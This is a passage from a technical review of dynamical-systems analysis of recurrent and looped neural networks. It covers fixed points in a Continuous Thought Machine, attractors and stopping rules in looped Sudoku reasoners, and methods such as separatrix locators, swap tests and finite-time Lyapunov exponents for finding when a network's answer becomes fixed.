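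Hannagan looked for fixed points by freezing the image features and the two things that carry the past, the synchronization record and each neuron's recent inputs. With these frozen, a tick becomes a map from one state to the next, and repeating it shows where the state would go if its memory stopped changing. The repetition converged for 3,055 of 3,072 combinations of image and tick. At the fixed points found, the spectral radius of the Jacobian (the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues) had a median of 0.15 and never exceeded 0.95, so small displacements die away, usually within a few repetitions.

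To search for other basins, Hannagan restarted the frozen map 3,456 times, using 64 images at three ticks. A third of the restarts began from random states of typical size, a third from random states three times as large, and a third from states the network had reached on other images. All ended at the fixed point already found.

The most informative restarts are those from other images' states. When a state taken from a picture of a dog was placed in the map for a picture of a boat, it went to the fixed point for the boat. If the network stored its answer in the choice of basin, the state should have stayed in the "dog" basin. The information that distinguishes the two pictures must therefore be in the frozen features and memory, which set the position of the fixed point.

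These restarts cannot rule out a small second basin in 4,096 dimensions. They also used ticks 8, 24 and 40, while all 17 cases that failed to converge were at ticks 4, 44 and 48. Hannagan ran four of those cases for 2,000 repetitions and none reached a fixed point, so the frozen map may occasionally have a different kind of attractor, such as a cycle.

### One tick behind

In the running network, the memory changes at every tick, and the fixed point moves with it. On average, the state is 41.4 from the current fixed point but only 5.9 from the previous one.

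A single variable shows why. Suppose the fixed point c moves 1 unit to the right at each tick, and the update shrinks the distance to it by the median spectral radius:

z(t+1) = c(t) + 0.15(z(t) − c(t)).

After a few ticks, z trails the current fixed point by 1/(1 − 0.15), or 1.18 units, and the previous one by 0.18. The ratio of the two distances is 6.7, close to the 7.0 that Hannagan measured. The lag therefore arises mostly because z contracts strongly towards a fixed point that then moves, but this contraction does not explain where the fixed point moves.

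Most of the target's motion is the same for every image. The average path over images accounts for 77 per cent of the squared motion per tick. Attention is not the main cause of the motion, since 97 per cent of it remained when Hannagan kept the first query for all 50 ticks. Accuracy fell from 0.723 to 0.480, however, so the sequence of queries clearly matters for the answer. Giving each image another image's queries lowered accuracy only to 0.675, so most of the sequence is a routine that the network repeats for every image.

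The state does not settle during the 50 ticks. Its steps get larger over time, so an arrival time for it would be meaningless. Meanwhile, the changes in the synchronization record, which determines the answer, become small and stay small.

### Decodable at the first tick

Every run starts from the same state, so information about the class has to enter during the run. Hannagan measured how soon it does by training linear decoders on 2,500 images from 50 classes, where chance accuracy is 0.02. At the first tick, the decoders' accuracy was 0.82 from the fixed point and 0.79 from the state.

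This might suggest that the network decides almost at once. However, a decoder given only the average of the image features scored 0.75, so most of this information was available before the recurrent neurons had done anything. The decoders' accuracy peaked at about 0.86 within six ticks. The CTM's own readout, restricted to the same 50 classes, began at 0.73 and reached its plateau of about 0.92 only at tick 13. (It could overtake the decoders because its training used all of ImageNet, while they had about 40 images per class.)

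The information also changes form. Hannagan calculated the distance and direction of each class's average fixed point from the shared path. At first these directions were almost unrelated to those at the final tick. They became fairly similar between ticks 6 and 16, less similar around tick 25, and then more similar again. A decoder trained on the final tick would therefore probably do badly on the first ticks, as in the dynamic coding that Spaak and colleagues found in monkeys.

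On the full problem with 1,000 classes, the CTM's preferred class kept changing for longer. Across 512 images, it differed from the final class in 38 per cent of cases at tick 4, 18 per cent at tick 8, 12 per cent at tick 16 and 8 per cent at tick 40. An analyst who decoded the class from the activity at tick 4 could easily conclude that the network had decided, although its preferred class would still change for more than a third of the images.

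But these percentages are not commitment times, which depend on the disturbances allowed and, for a summed readout, on how much of the sum is still to come. Suppose that each tick so far has added m to one class's lead over its nearest rival, and that each remaining tick could take away at most b. The answer at tick 50 is safe after k ticks if

km > (50 − k)b.

The commitment time is tick 26 if b equals m and tick 38 if b is three times m. By then the lead is too large to reverse in the remaining ticks, so the calculation does not involve a separatrix.

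### Freezing, shuffling and rescaling

Hannagan's interventions test which features of the trajectory the answer depends on. The first froze the state after tick 4 but let the record keep accumulating it, which added 46 more copies of the same state to the sum. Accuracy at tick 50 fell from 0.73 to 0.28. Freezing the state after tick 10 or 20 gave an accuracy of 0.02 to 0.03.

Even 20 normal ticks did not protect the answer from 30 bad ones, so the network does not commit early to an answer that can survive this kind of disturbance. The results also rule out that the later ticks merely repeat an answer already present in the state. A single state still contains plenty of information about the class, as the decoders showed. But training fitted the readout's weights to records built from many different states, and a record dominated by one state is unlike any it was trained on. It remains unclear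 why freezing later does more damage.

In the second intervention, Hannagan fed the original states into the record in random order. The final accuracy was 0.72 in both the original and the random order, so the readout does not depend on the sequence of states, unlike in the oscillator network of Jacobs and colleagues. With almost no forgetting, the formula for the record already implies this result, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Hannagan left the states themselves unchanged, so the experiment does not test whether the network could have produced them in a different order. It probably could not, since each state depends on the ones before it.

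The probabilities normally concentrate on fewer classes as the ticks pass, and their entropy falls from 0.52 of its maximum to 0.05. In the third intervention, Hannagan rescaled the class scores to the same overall size at every tick, which cannot change which class is ahead. The entropy then stayed between 0.03 and 0.12 from the first tick onwards. So most of the apparent gain in certainty comes from larger scores, and that gain is not a good measure of accumulating evidence.

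The division by √t probably explains much of this growth. If the average product of two neurons stays the same, the sum grows in proportion to t and the record in proportion to √t, so the record is about 7 times as large at tick 50 as at tick 1. With two classes, increasing the leading class's score advantage from 1 to 7 raises its probability from 0.73 to 0.999. Hannagan's formula divides by t, which would not produce this growth, but the formula and code that Darlow and colleagues published divide by √t. Certainty is still somewhat useful in practice, since Darlow and colleagues found that from about tick 15 onwards, the answer from the most certain tick so far was more accurate than the current answer.

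### Amplification without a known role

Each frozen map pulls the state towards one point, but it can stretch some displacements first. The largest singular value of the Jacobian had a median of 3.2 and reached 74. Training produces most of the Jacobian's non-normality. When Hannagan replaced the recurrent part with an untrained one and kept the trained image network, the ratio of the largest singular value to the spectral radius fell from about 23 to about 7. In the trained network, nearly all of the Jacobian's size lies above the diagonal of its Schur form, a pattern that Murphy and Miller called balanced amplification.

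Darlow and colleagues had arranged the neurons on a map by response pattern and seen activity travel across it in slow waves, to which they assigned no function. Hannagan tested whether this hidden feedforward chain produced the waves. If it did, neurons further along the chain should have peaked later, but the rank correlation between chain position and peak time was −0.08.

This test is weaker than it looks because a Schur form depends on the order in which the eigenvalues are listed. Hannagan notes that this order is arbitrary, so a neuron's position in the chain is partly arbitrary too. A better argument is that the Jacobian changes at every tick, so no single chain could organise a wave that lasts for most of the run. Ordering the neurons by when the moving fixed point activates them reproduces the wave, but this mostly restates the fact that the state follows the fixed point one tick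 later. What gives the path its shape is still unknown.

Two smaller CTMs suggest that this kind of classifier doesn't need amplification. One recognises handwritten digits with 95% accuracy, and the other sorts small photographs into ten classes with 84% accuracy. Both have strongly attracting fixed points, but their median largest singular values are only 0.49 and 0.36, so they rarely amplify anything. Amplification might still help with ImageNet, which is harder. To test this, one could remove the most amplified directions from the state at each tick and measure the loss of accuracy, much as Maheswaranathan and Sussillo did with the modifier plane in their sentiment network.

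### A basin map for every tick

All the ImageNet results come from one trained model. Most use no more than 1,000 images, one per class, and the three interventions use 512. The results may differ on other tasks. In a CTM trained on mazes, Darlow and colleagues found meaningful forgetting in about 3 per cent of the pairs, so the order of states could matter more there.

For this model, a basin map drawn at one tick correctly predicts that the next state will lie close to the current fixed point, wherever the state is now, and that a brief push to the state will fade within a few ticks. But the products from those ticks stay in the record, so the push can still affect the answer after the state has recovered.

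Each image appears to have only one basin, so the map cannot explain the choice of class. Mapping the whole network, with the record included in the state, does not solve this problem. For pairs without forgetting, the sum under the square root grows by 1 at every tick, so this larger system has no fixed points to map.

The positions of the successive fixed points may be more useful than their basins. The state stays close to the previous fixed point, so one could replace every state in the record with that point and check whether the CTM still gives the same answers. If it did, the path of fixed points would be enough to describe how the network classifies an image. But one could not use it to predict the answer in advance, because finding each fixed point requires the memory the network has built up by that tick.

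## Looped reasoning models: answers that settle before the hidden state

In a Continuous Thought Machine, the record of past activity changes the update rule at every tick. Looped reasoning models have no such record. They apply the same block of layers to a hidden state z again and again,

z(t+1) = f(z(t); x),

where x is the problem, which stays fixed until the model answers. The dynamics are therefore autonomous, and a basin map drawn for x should describe them well. Several research groups go further and treat reasoning itself as convergence. On their view, the state moves to a fixed point, and a readout decodes the answer from it.

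Looping adds depth without adding parameters. In *Equilibrium Reasoners*, Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026) compared two networks on Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard 9 × 9 puzzles. A network of 42 different blocks solved 2.6 per cent of the test puzzles, while one that applied the same two blocks 21 times solved 32.6 per cent with about a twentieth of the parameters.

### From the Hierarchical Reasoning Model to fixed-point designs

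The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which Guan Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, has 27 million parameters and two recurrent modules. Es'kin and Smorkalov set out its equations in *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2026). The low-level module updates at every step, using its own state, the high-level state and the puzzle. The high-level module updates once every few steps, completing a cycle. A few cycles make up a segment. HRM runs up to 16 segments, and a small extra output estimates when to halt. It solves 55 per cent of Sudoku-Extreme after training on transformed copies of 1,000 puzzles. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM, also known as the Tiny Reasoning Model) does better with 5 to 7 million parameters, using one two-layer network in both roles.

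HRM's training method assumes a fixed point. The exact gradient at a fixed point contains the factor (I − J)⁻¹, where J is the Jacobian and I is the identity matrix. HRM drops this factor, which is reasonable only if the state has converged and J is small.

The 2026 designs make the assumption explicit. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model (FPRM), which stops when another pass would barely change the state. In *Solve the Loop*, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) describe Attractor Models, which refine an initial guess until it is nearly a fixed point and then decode it. Es'kin and Smorkalov add training penalties that push their Contraction Mapping Model towards a stable equilibrium. Huang and colleagues start each training run from a random state and add a little noise at every step, so that correct fixed points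 attract states from many directions.

These models all do well on Sudoku, but their scores vary between laboratories. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad reported 91.4 per cent for their 27-million-parameter model, while Movahedi and colleagues got 71.4 per cent when they tried to reproduce it.

### Wrong answers that attract the state

A basin map suggests that a model may make errors because some puzzles have a second attractor that decodes to a wrong answer. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, looked for such attractors in HRM. Averaged over many puzzles, the error falls smoothly from segment to segment. On a single hard puzzle, it usually drops to a moderate level, stays there for many segments, and then either falls abruptly to zero or never reaches it.

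Ren and Liu sorted the trajectories into four patterns. In two of them the state reaches the solution, either within a few segments or after lingering elsewhere and then jumping to it. In the other two the state either wanders without settling or converges to a fixed point with a wrong answer. Ren and Liu do not say how many puzzles follow each pattern, so the share of errors caused by wrong fixed points is unknown.

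Ren and Liu started HRM from many states in a two-dimensional plane for one puzzle of the lingering kind. A clear line separated the starts nearer the correct fixed point from those nearer the wrong one. HRM reached the solution in one or two segments from the first group, but it stayed at the wrong fixed point for a long and variable number of segments, or for good, from the second. Ren and Liu also counted the repeated digits in the decoded grids. The wrong fixed point was a shallow local minimum of this count, which rose slightly on the way to the correct fixed point before dropping to zero.

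The line in the plane looks like a separatrix, but the lingering runs make that uncertain. HRM is deterministic and its input is constant, so a state that leaves the neighbourhood of a fixed point for good was never in that point's basin. In those runs the wrong fixed point may be a saddle, or there may be only the ghost of a fixed point. The line would then separate fast routes to the solution from slow ones. This hardly matters for a readout after 16 segments, since a state that would have left at segment 20 still gives the wrong answer. It does matter for the remedy, because more segments would help a slow run but not a trapped one.

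HRM also fails in the opposite way. Ren and Liu gave it grids missing only one row or one cell, and it kept the correct answer only about 75 per cent of the time. Often it found the solution in the first segments and then moved away from it. The correct answer appeared during the transient, and a map of the attractors would have predicted the later, wrong answer. HRM had trained only on very hard puzzles, and adding partly solved copies of them to the training set eliminated the problem.

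### Remedies

Ren and Liu gave HRM more attempts at each puzzle in two ways. One was to relabel the digits, for example by swapping all the 3s and 7s, which produces an equivalent puzzle that HRM treats as new. The other was to use ten versions of the network saved at different points in training. In both cases they took a majority vote among the runs that halted.

| Change to HRM | Accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme |
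|---|---|
| None | 55.0% |
| Ten saved versions | 64.2% |
| Relabelled digits | 73.2% |
| Both | 85.4% |
| Partly solved puzzles in training | 59.9% |
| The same, with ten saved versions | 79.3% |
| The same, with relabelled digits | 78.4% |
| All three | 96.9% |

Combining all three also raised accuracy on 30 × 30 mazes from 74.5 to 93.3 per cent, although wrong attractors were rarer there and most failures came from states that did not settle.

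The gains are consistent with the basin explanation but don't prove it. Relabelling changes x, and a different saved version changes f, so each attempt has its own basins. Voting would also help any model whose mistakes differ from one attempt to the next. A cleaner test would keep the puzzle and the network the same and change only the starting state. When Ren and Liu perturbed the hidden state directly, they usually disrupted the computation, and they found no consistent route to the solution.

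Huang and colleagues could run this test because they had trained their model from random starts. With 64 iterations, the model solved 93.0 per cent of Sudoku-Extreme from one start and 99.8 per cent by combining 128 starts. The starting state clearly matters, but that could be because it determines the basin or the travel time.

Their results on a smaller set of puzzles help separate the two. A single start solved 90.9 per cent of the puzzles in 64 iterations and 96.1 per cent in 1,024, so running longer removed more than half of the errors. Unless noise carried those states across a boundary, they were already in the right basin at 64 iterations but had not yet reached its attractor. Combining 128 starts of 64 iterations each solved 97.9 per cent, so different starts helped with some puzzles that a single long run did not solve.

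### Why the answer can settle first

The readout picks the highest-scoring digit for each cell, so it gives the same grid for a whole region of states around a fixed point. Huang and colleagues work out how large this region must be. Let γ be the smallest lead of a correct digit over its nearest rival at the fixed point, and G the most that any such lead can change per unit of distance. Every state within γ/G of the fixed point then decodes correctly. If each pass also shrinks distances by a factor L below 1, a state that moves by R in the next pass is at most R/(1 − L) from the fixed point. The answer is therefore safe once

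R < (1 − L)γ/G.

With L = 0.95, γ = 2 and G = 0.5, the digits can no longer change once the movement falls below 0.2. A stopping rule with a threshold of 0.001 therefore keeps the model running longer than necessary. This assumes that the fixed point is correct, because near a wrong one, a movement this small shows only that the model has converged.

Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, identified one reason why the wait can be so long. Near a solution, they split the state's displacement from the fixed point into two parts. One part, u, is the amount of the slowest oscillating pattern, and e is everything else. They measure u with left eigenvectors, as Mante and colleagues did for evidence, so to a first approximation u evolves by itself. But u also drives e. In the simplest case,

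u(t+1) = −0.95u(t),  e(t+1) = 0.5e(t) + 0.29u(t).

On its own, e would halve at every step, while u changes sign each time and loses only 5 per cent of its size. The solution, if both start at 1, is

e(t) = 1.2 × 0.5^t − 0.2 × (−0.95)^t.

The first term soon vanishes, leaving the second, so e ends up decaying as slowly as u. It takes 104 steps for e to come within 0.001 of zero and stay there. If we halve u at the start, it takes 90 steps, because the oscillation is smaller but fades at the same rate. If we remove u, it takes 10. If the decoded answer is correct whenever e is between −0.5 and 0.5, then it is correct from step 2 onwards in all three cases.

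### Removing the oscillation, late and early

Park and Rusch tried the same intervention on FPRM and HRM. They waited until the state was close enough to a correct solution for the linear approximation to hold, multiplied u by 1, 0.5 or 0 while leaving e alone, and let the original network continue. The later movement of e closely matched the prediction from the Jacobian. Removing u made the state settle about as many steps sooner as predicted and did not change the decoded answer.

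In FPRM the slow part flips from one side of the solution to the other at nearly every step, while in HRM it spirals inwards, typically turning by about 4 degrees per step. Factoring out the oscillation reduced the median settling time from 218 to 162 layer evaluations in FPRM and from 768 to 672 in HRM. These reductions are much smaller than in the two-variable example, so the oscillation accounts for only part of the delay. Park and Rusch selected solutions where the slowest pattern was an oscillation. The results do not apply to puzzles on which the state never approaches a correct fixed point.

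Park and Rusch ran a separate test on FPRM to check whether the oscillation was useful. From a chosen moment onwards, they halved the alternating part of every update. When they began before the decoded answer had stabilised, final accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points and the answer took longer to stabilise. Starting after it had stabilised did not change accuracy.

As a control, they removed a similar amount of movement in a direction that did not oscillate. This lowered the score by 1.1 points, which is not clearly different from zero. However, the 95 per cent interval for early suppression, a loss of 0.6 to 13.1 points, overlaps the interval for the control. The test is fairly good evidence that early suppression does harm, but weaker evidence that the network needs the oscillation itself.

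After FPRM's answer stabilises, this kind of disturbance no longer seems to change it. But Park and Rusch identify the point of stabilisation in hindsight, as the point after which the answer stays the same for the rest of the run, so a model could not use it directly to decide when to stop.

### Orbits, drifts and cycles

Looped language models do not all converge either. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four of them on school mathematics problems and measured how far the state at each loop was from the state after 128 loops. Three models, Huginn, Parcae and a converted Llama, settled quickly, while the fourth, Ouro, kept drifting.

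Blayney and colleagues describe the settled models as following a cycle. The state differs between layers because each one transforms it, but it is the same each time it returns to a given layer, so the "cycle" is a single fixed point observed at different layers, not a limit cycle. Other researchers have found true orbits, particularly on words that need longer computation. Blayney and colleagues agree that these exist but found that the vast majority of words reach a fixed point.

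They trace much of the difference to whether the model receives the problem again at every loop. In randomly initialised networks, every design was unstable without this repeated input. Most designs settled when it was included, but one with Ouro's arrangement of normalisation layers did not.

Ouro gives its best answers during the transient. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* that its accuracy on such problems peaks after a few loops and is 20.47 per cent below the peak after 8 loops. Training it to approach stable fixed points reduced the drop to 8.26 per cent and raised the peak. Stability alone was not enough, because in small networks trained on addition, some designs kept the state bounded but led it to attractors that gave poor answers.

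A model's dynamics cannot be inferred from its high accuracy. Kim (2026), in *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers*, trained networks with the same architecture to the same accuracy and found that their dynamics depended strongly on the random initial weights. Some had attractors that disappear in a fold (also called a saddle-node bifurcation), while in others the fixed point gave way to a rotating motion. The time needed for an answer followed the scaling law for folds only in the first group.

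### Six steps of latent reasoning

Language models can also compute without writing words through latent chain-of-thought, in which the model feeds its hidden state back in as the next input. In *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026) analysed two such methods, CODI and COCONUT, in a model with 124 million parameters. For 8,792 mathematics problems, they measured the length of each step the hidden state took, the angle between successive steps and the total length of the path. They concluded that CODI behaves like a stable attractor and COCONUT like an unstable, expanding system.

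Each path has only six states, which is too few to establish an attractor. The measure of stability is also unreliable. It is the logarithm of the ratio between one step's length and the previous one's, and Duraipandian and colleagues interpret negative values as convergence. But a negative value only shows that one trajectory is slowing down, and nearby trajectories may still be moving away from it. For example, at a saddle where x doubles and y halves at each step, a trajectory that starts at (0, 1) takes steps half as long each time, so the measure stays at −0.69. Yet the distance between this trajectory and one that starts at (0.001, 1) doubles at every step.

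Duraipandian and colleagues' perturbation test is more informative because it compares neighbouring paths. After they added small or moderate noise to the input, the paths that led to wrong answers moved further from their originals than those that led to correct ones. The path lengths are harder to interpret because the paper's discussion associates correct answers in CODI with shorter paths, while the distributions in its appendix show slightly longer paths for correct answers. Correct and incorrect paths nearly coincide in the main directions of variation, so those directions show how far the computation has gone but not whether it is succeeding.

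### When should the loop stop?

A rule that waits for the hidden state to stop moving can wait too long. Park and Rusch found that FPRM stopped after a median of 122 steps on Sudoku-Extreme, but that the slowest 5 per cent of puzzles took at least 3,769. The rule can also stop at a wrong fixed point, and 8.9 per cent of FPRM's stops came with a wrong answer. If the state drifts or orbits, the rule may never stop the model. In a model like Ouro, waiting makes the answer worse.

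FPRM uses damping to help the hidden state settle sooner. When progress stalls, it moves only a fraction η of the way to the next state, which changes each eigenvalue λ of the Jacobian to 1 − η(1 − λ). With η = 0.5, an eigenvalue of −0.98, which makes the state flip back and forth for many steps, becomes 0.01, and the oscillation nearly vanishes in one step. The same damping would make a slow spiral like HRM's settle even more slowly, because an eigenvalue of size 0.97 at an angle of 3.9 degrees would become one of size 0.984.

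Damping also changes the basins of attraction. At λ = −1.05 the fixed point repels nearby states, but with η = 0.5 the eigenvalue becomes −0.025 and the same point attracts them. An analyst who mapped the undamped loop would miss an attractor that the damped model can reach. Movahedi and colleagues got their best accuracy with damping in both training and use. This result need not conflict with the harm from early suppression, because their model trains with damping and increases it only after progress stalls.

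Park and Rusch instead ignore some of the hidden state's movement. Their Quotient Recurrent Reasoner can rotate the state of each Sudoku cell by any angle without affecting the answer, and its stopping rule disregards these rotations. The model stopped after a median of 27 steps, and only 0.1 per cent of its stops were wrong, but it had not stopped on 2 per cent of puzzles after 35,000 steps. It also differs from FPRM in other ways, so these results can't be attributed to the stopping rule alone. A variant that allowed only a single rotation shared by all cells solved 91.3 per cent of the puzzles without ever meeting its stopping condition, which shows that the hidden state can be a misleading guide to whether the model has reached an answer.

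Other rules can stop a model before its state comes to rest. Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025), in *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, stop a looped language model according to how its step size is changing, which worked better than using the step size alone. Huang and colleagues' model learns when to stop. Its halting output reduced the average run from 1,024 iterations to 58.7, while accuracy fell only from 96.1 to 95.3 per cent. But learned halting is not always reliable. When Movahedi and colleagues tested a modified TRM on sequences four times as long as in training, enabling its halting output reduced accuracy from 91.4 to 65.3 per cent. FPRM, which runs until it converges, scored 98.1 per cent.

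The simplest alternative is to stop when the decoded answer has stayed the same for several steps. This would avoid waiting for a harmless oscillation to end, but it would probably also stop HRM when it is only temporarily stuck at a wrong answer. For Sudoku, a better test is whether the completed grid preserves the original clues and repeats no digit in any row, column or box. A grid that passes is the solution, so the program can stop even if the hidden state is still changing.

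## Methods that follow the trajectory

Few tasks can be checked as simply as a finished Sudoku grid. In other kinds of networks, finding out when the answer became fixed requires studying either the boundaries between basins or the path the state actually takes. Methods that follow the path can handle an early readout and a changing input, but their findings apply to fewer cases. Their value is easiest to judge by comparing them with the best current method for locating the boundaries.

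### A function that is zero on the separatrix

For a network that follows dx/dt = f(x), Dabholkar and Barak look for a function ψ of the state that grows exponentially along every trajectory, at some positive rate λ. By the chain rule, this means

∇ψ(x)·f(x) = λψ(x).

Mathematicians call such a function a Koopman eigenfunction. At a saddle, f is zero, so ψ must be zero too. A state on the separatrix moves towards the saddle, and a nonzero ψ would grow along the way instead of shrinking to zero, so ψ must be zero along the whole separatrix. Inside a basin, ψ grows without limit as the state approaches the attractor. The quantity x/√(1 − x²), which solved the double well, is that system's eigenfunction for λ = 1.

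In larger systems, Dabholkar and Barak train a neural network on random states to learn ψ by reducing the mean squared difference between the two sides of the equation. A function that is zero everywhere would also satisfy the equation, so they divide this error by the error they get after shuffling the values of ψ among the states. Multiplying ψ by a different constant in each basin also gives a solution, and if one constant is zero, a whole basin looks like a separatrix. They discourage this with a penalty on the average value of ψ. In a system with several separatrices, one function may detect only some of them. Dabholkar and Barak therefore locate a few boundary points by bisection, train several functions on states around those points and combine the results.

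They tested the method on a 64-unit network that stores one bit. They drew random curves between its two attractors and ran the network from 100 points on each curve to find where the outcome changed. The function ψ crossed zero at nearly the same places. Training took about five minutes on a machine with four older graphics cards. The method also recovered the boundary between two stable limit cycles, which contains no fixed point. The UniReps blog post *Separatrix Locator* describes a version of the method that keeps ψ between −1 and 1. It also describes a similar test on a 668-unit network that other researchers had fitted to recordings from the motor cortex of mice.

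Once ψ is known, a second optimisation finds the nearest state where ψ is zero, which gives the smallest push that changes the eventual outcome. In the 64-unit and 668-unit networks, this push was smaller than one aimed at the other attractor. Dabholkar and Barak also limit the push to chosen neurons, as an experimenter stimulating a brain would have to.

The method requires a constant input and the network's equations throughout the region of interest. A small training error does not guarantee that the boundary is in the right place. Even a perfect ψ predicts only where the state will eventually go, so it has the same limits as any basin map.

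### A pulse that changes the answer without crossing the boundary

A small example shows how much those limits matter. It adds an input to the two-variable decision network from the section on memory:

dx/dt = x − x³ + 3y + u(t),  dy/dt = −y.

The state starts at (−0.2, 0.2). The input u is zero except for a pulse of −1 from t = 0.5 to t = 0.65, and the answer is the sign of x at t = 1. Without the pulse, x is 0.16 at that time and the answer is "right". The pulse lowers x at t = 1 to −0.065, which changes the answer to "left".

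For zero input, ψ near the saddle is approximately x + 1.5y, and the separatrix passes through x = −0.31 at y = 0.2. The state starts to the right of this boundary and stays there throughout, although it comes within 0.018 of the boundary at the end of the pulse. After the readout, x rises through zero at t = 1.45 and settles at 1. The zero-input separatrix therefore predicts "right" at every moment of the trial, which matches the eventual outcome but not the answer at the readout. A map drawn for u = −1 is no better, because its only attractor is on the left and it would predict "left" for every start.

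### Changing the future at each moment

The most direct way to find a commitment time is to rerun the trial with different later inputs. The analyst saves the network's state at some moment, continues the run from there with another input from the stated class, and checks whether the answer changes. The analyst then repeats the test from later moments until the answer stops changing. In an input-swap test, the replacement input comes from another trial, ideally one with the opposite answer.

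In the example, replacing the rest of the trial with the rest of one without a pulse amounts to ending the pulse early. The answer returns to "right" if the swap happens before t = 0.605 and stays "left" if it happens later. If the other trial has a pulse of +1 at the same time, the swap can reverse the answer until t = 0.627. A single sudden push of size 0.05, in the best direction, can still reverse it until t = 0.82.

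Each of the three numbers is a correct commitment time for its own class of disturbances. The trajectory never crosses the zero-input separatrix, so none of them matches a crossing time.

The number of partial runs is the number of trials times the number of moments tested times the number of continuations. With 100 trials, 50 moments and 20 continuations, that is 100,000 partial runs, which takes little compute for a small network but a lot for a large one. Suppose the class consists of input sequences, and switching from the original input to any of them at a later time gives another member of the class. Then a committed answer stays committed, so the analyst can find the commitment time by bisection instead of testing every moment.

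Bisection is unreliable for single pushes because a later push can have a larger effect than an earlier one. In the first example of non-normal amplification, a push of 1 to x₂ changes x₁ by 3.68 after one unit of time but by only 1.49 after three. If the readout is at t = 3, an analyst who tried pushes only at t = 0 would underestimate how easily a push at t = 2 can change the answer.

Random continuations also tend to put the commitment time too early, because the sample may miss a continuation that would have reversed the answer. Using gradients to search for the most damaging continuation helps. Large pushes can put the commitment time too late, because they can move the network into states it never visits in normal use, and a reversal from there may have little bearing on ordinary trials. Hannagan's freezing experiments on the image classifier may have this problem. Experimenters can't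 replay the same trial in an animal, so estimates such as the commitment times in rats have to be statistical.

### Decoding an answer early

A decoder can predict the answer long before the answer is fixed. Suppose the pulse comes at the same time on every trial, y always starts at 0.2, and only the starting value of x varies. The answer is then "left" if x starts below −0.18 and "right" if it starts above. A decoder trained on the state at t = 0 could learn this rule and predict every answer. Yet when x starts at −0.2, ending the pulse at any time before t = 0.605 reverses the answer.

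The decoder succeeds because it learns what usually follows each state, including the effect of a pulse that has not yet arrived. High accuracy shows that the state and the usual later inputs together determine the answer. Testing whether the state alone has already fixed the answer requires changing those inputs.

Failure to decode information is only weak evidence that the information is absent. A linear decoder can miss information that is encoded nonlinearly, and a decoder trained at one moment can fail at another if the code changes, as it does in the memory networks. A graph of decoding accuracy should therefore also show the result of a swap test.

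### Sensitivity along the actual path

Testing every possible push is impractical in a network with thousands of units. For small pushes, Jacobians make this unnecessary. If J_t is the Jacobian at the state and input that the network actually had at step t, a small displacement at step t becomes

δx(T) = J_(T−1) ··· J_(t+1) J_t δx(t)

at the readout. The order matters, because each matrix acts on the result of the one to its right. To find the effect on the answer, one starts with the gradient of the readout score at T and works backwards:

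g(t) = J_tᵀ g(t+1).

The vector g(t) gives the sensitivity of the score to every unit at step t. If the readout uses the history of states, the calculation must also add each state's direct effect on the score at that state's step. The calculation is backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, so one backward pass gives the sensitivities at all steps and takes a few times as much computation as running the trial once. Multiplying g by the input weights gives the sensitivity to the input.

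In the example, the score is x at t = 1, and g at the start is (2.63, 3.47). A push of 0.01 therefore changes the score by about 0.026 if it acts on x and 0.035 if it acts on y. Dividing the size of the score, 0.065, by the length of g gives the smallest push that reverses the answer.

| Time | Smallest push that reverses the answer | Smallest push across the zero-input separatrix |
|---|---|---|
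| 0 | 0.015 | 0.057 |
| 0.5 | 0.029 | 0.092 |
| 0.65 | 0.037 | 0.018 |
| 0.8 | 0.048 | 0.021 |
| 1 | 0.065 | 0.025 |

Reversing the answer also requires a push to the right, whereas crossing the separatrix requires a push to the left, which makes the answer "left" more secure. An experimenter who used the separatrix to design a stimulus to reverse the answer would push the wrong way at every moment of this trial. The disagreement shrinks if the readout is later. For a state that remains near the saddle, g turns towards (1, 1.5), the direction perpendicular to the separatrix.

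Because the calculation is linear, it can fail badly for large pushes. Suppose a device reads x in the double well at t = 10 after a start at 0.01. The state has almost reached the attractor, and a small change in the start changes x at the readout by only 0.002 times as much. Extrapolating from this figure, reversing the answer would take a push of nearly 500, but a push of just over 0.01 at the start is enough. Low sensitivity therefore does not prove commitment. The gradient is better used to choose directions, which can then be tested by running the network with real pushes.

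The Jacobians also have to be computed along the driven trajectory. In many models, the input adds to each unit's drive and does not appear in the formula for the Jacobian, but it changes the states at which the formula is evaluated. *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (2020) shows that this indirect effect can be strong. Driving a chaotic network with a fixed sequence of noise reduced both the dimension of the attractor and the rate at which the network's chaos generates uncertainty.

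### Ridges where outcomes diverge

The same product of Jacobians can show where neighbouring starts lead to different outcomes. Let M be the product over a window of length T, and σ its largest singular value. The finite-time Lyapunov exponent, or FTLE, converts this growth factor into an average rate:

FTLE = (1/T) ln σ.

An analyst calculates this number for a grid of starting states and looks for ridges, lines where it is highest. Neighbouring states on opposite sides of a basin boundary end far apart, so the boundary should appear as a ridge.

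Marraffa and colleagues did this for their 100-unit context network. They chose a plane through its unstable fixed point, held the input constant, ran the network from a grid of states in the plane, and estimated M from the differences between neighbouring runs. The ridges lay where the saddle's stable manifold, which separates the two basins, cuts through the plane. With constant input, the FTLE thus gives much the same information as ψ, but it can also be used when the input varies.

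For starts with y = 0.2, the example has four different boundaries:

| Starting value of x at which the result changes | Without the pulse | With the pulse |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of x at t = 1 | −0.26 | −0.18 |
| Eventual attractor | −0.31 | −0.22 |

With the pulse included and a window of 10 units, the FTLE has a sharp ridge at −0.22, where it is about 1.05. At −0.2, the starting state used above, it is about −0.7. The ridge correctly places this state among those that eventually go right. The zero-input separatrix, at −0.31, gives the wrong eventual outcome for every starting state between −0.31 and −0.22, because the pulse carries those states across it.

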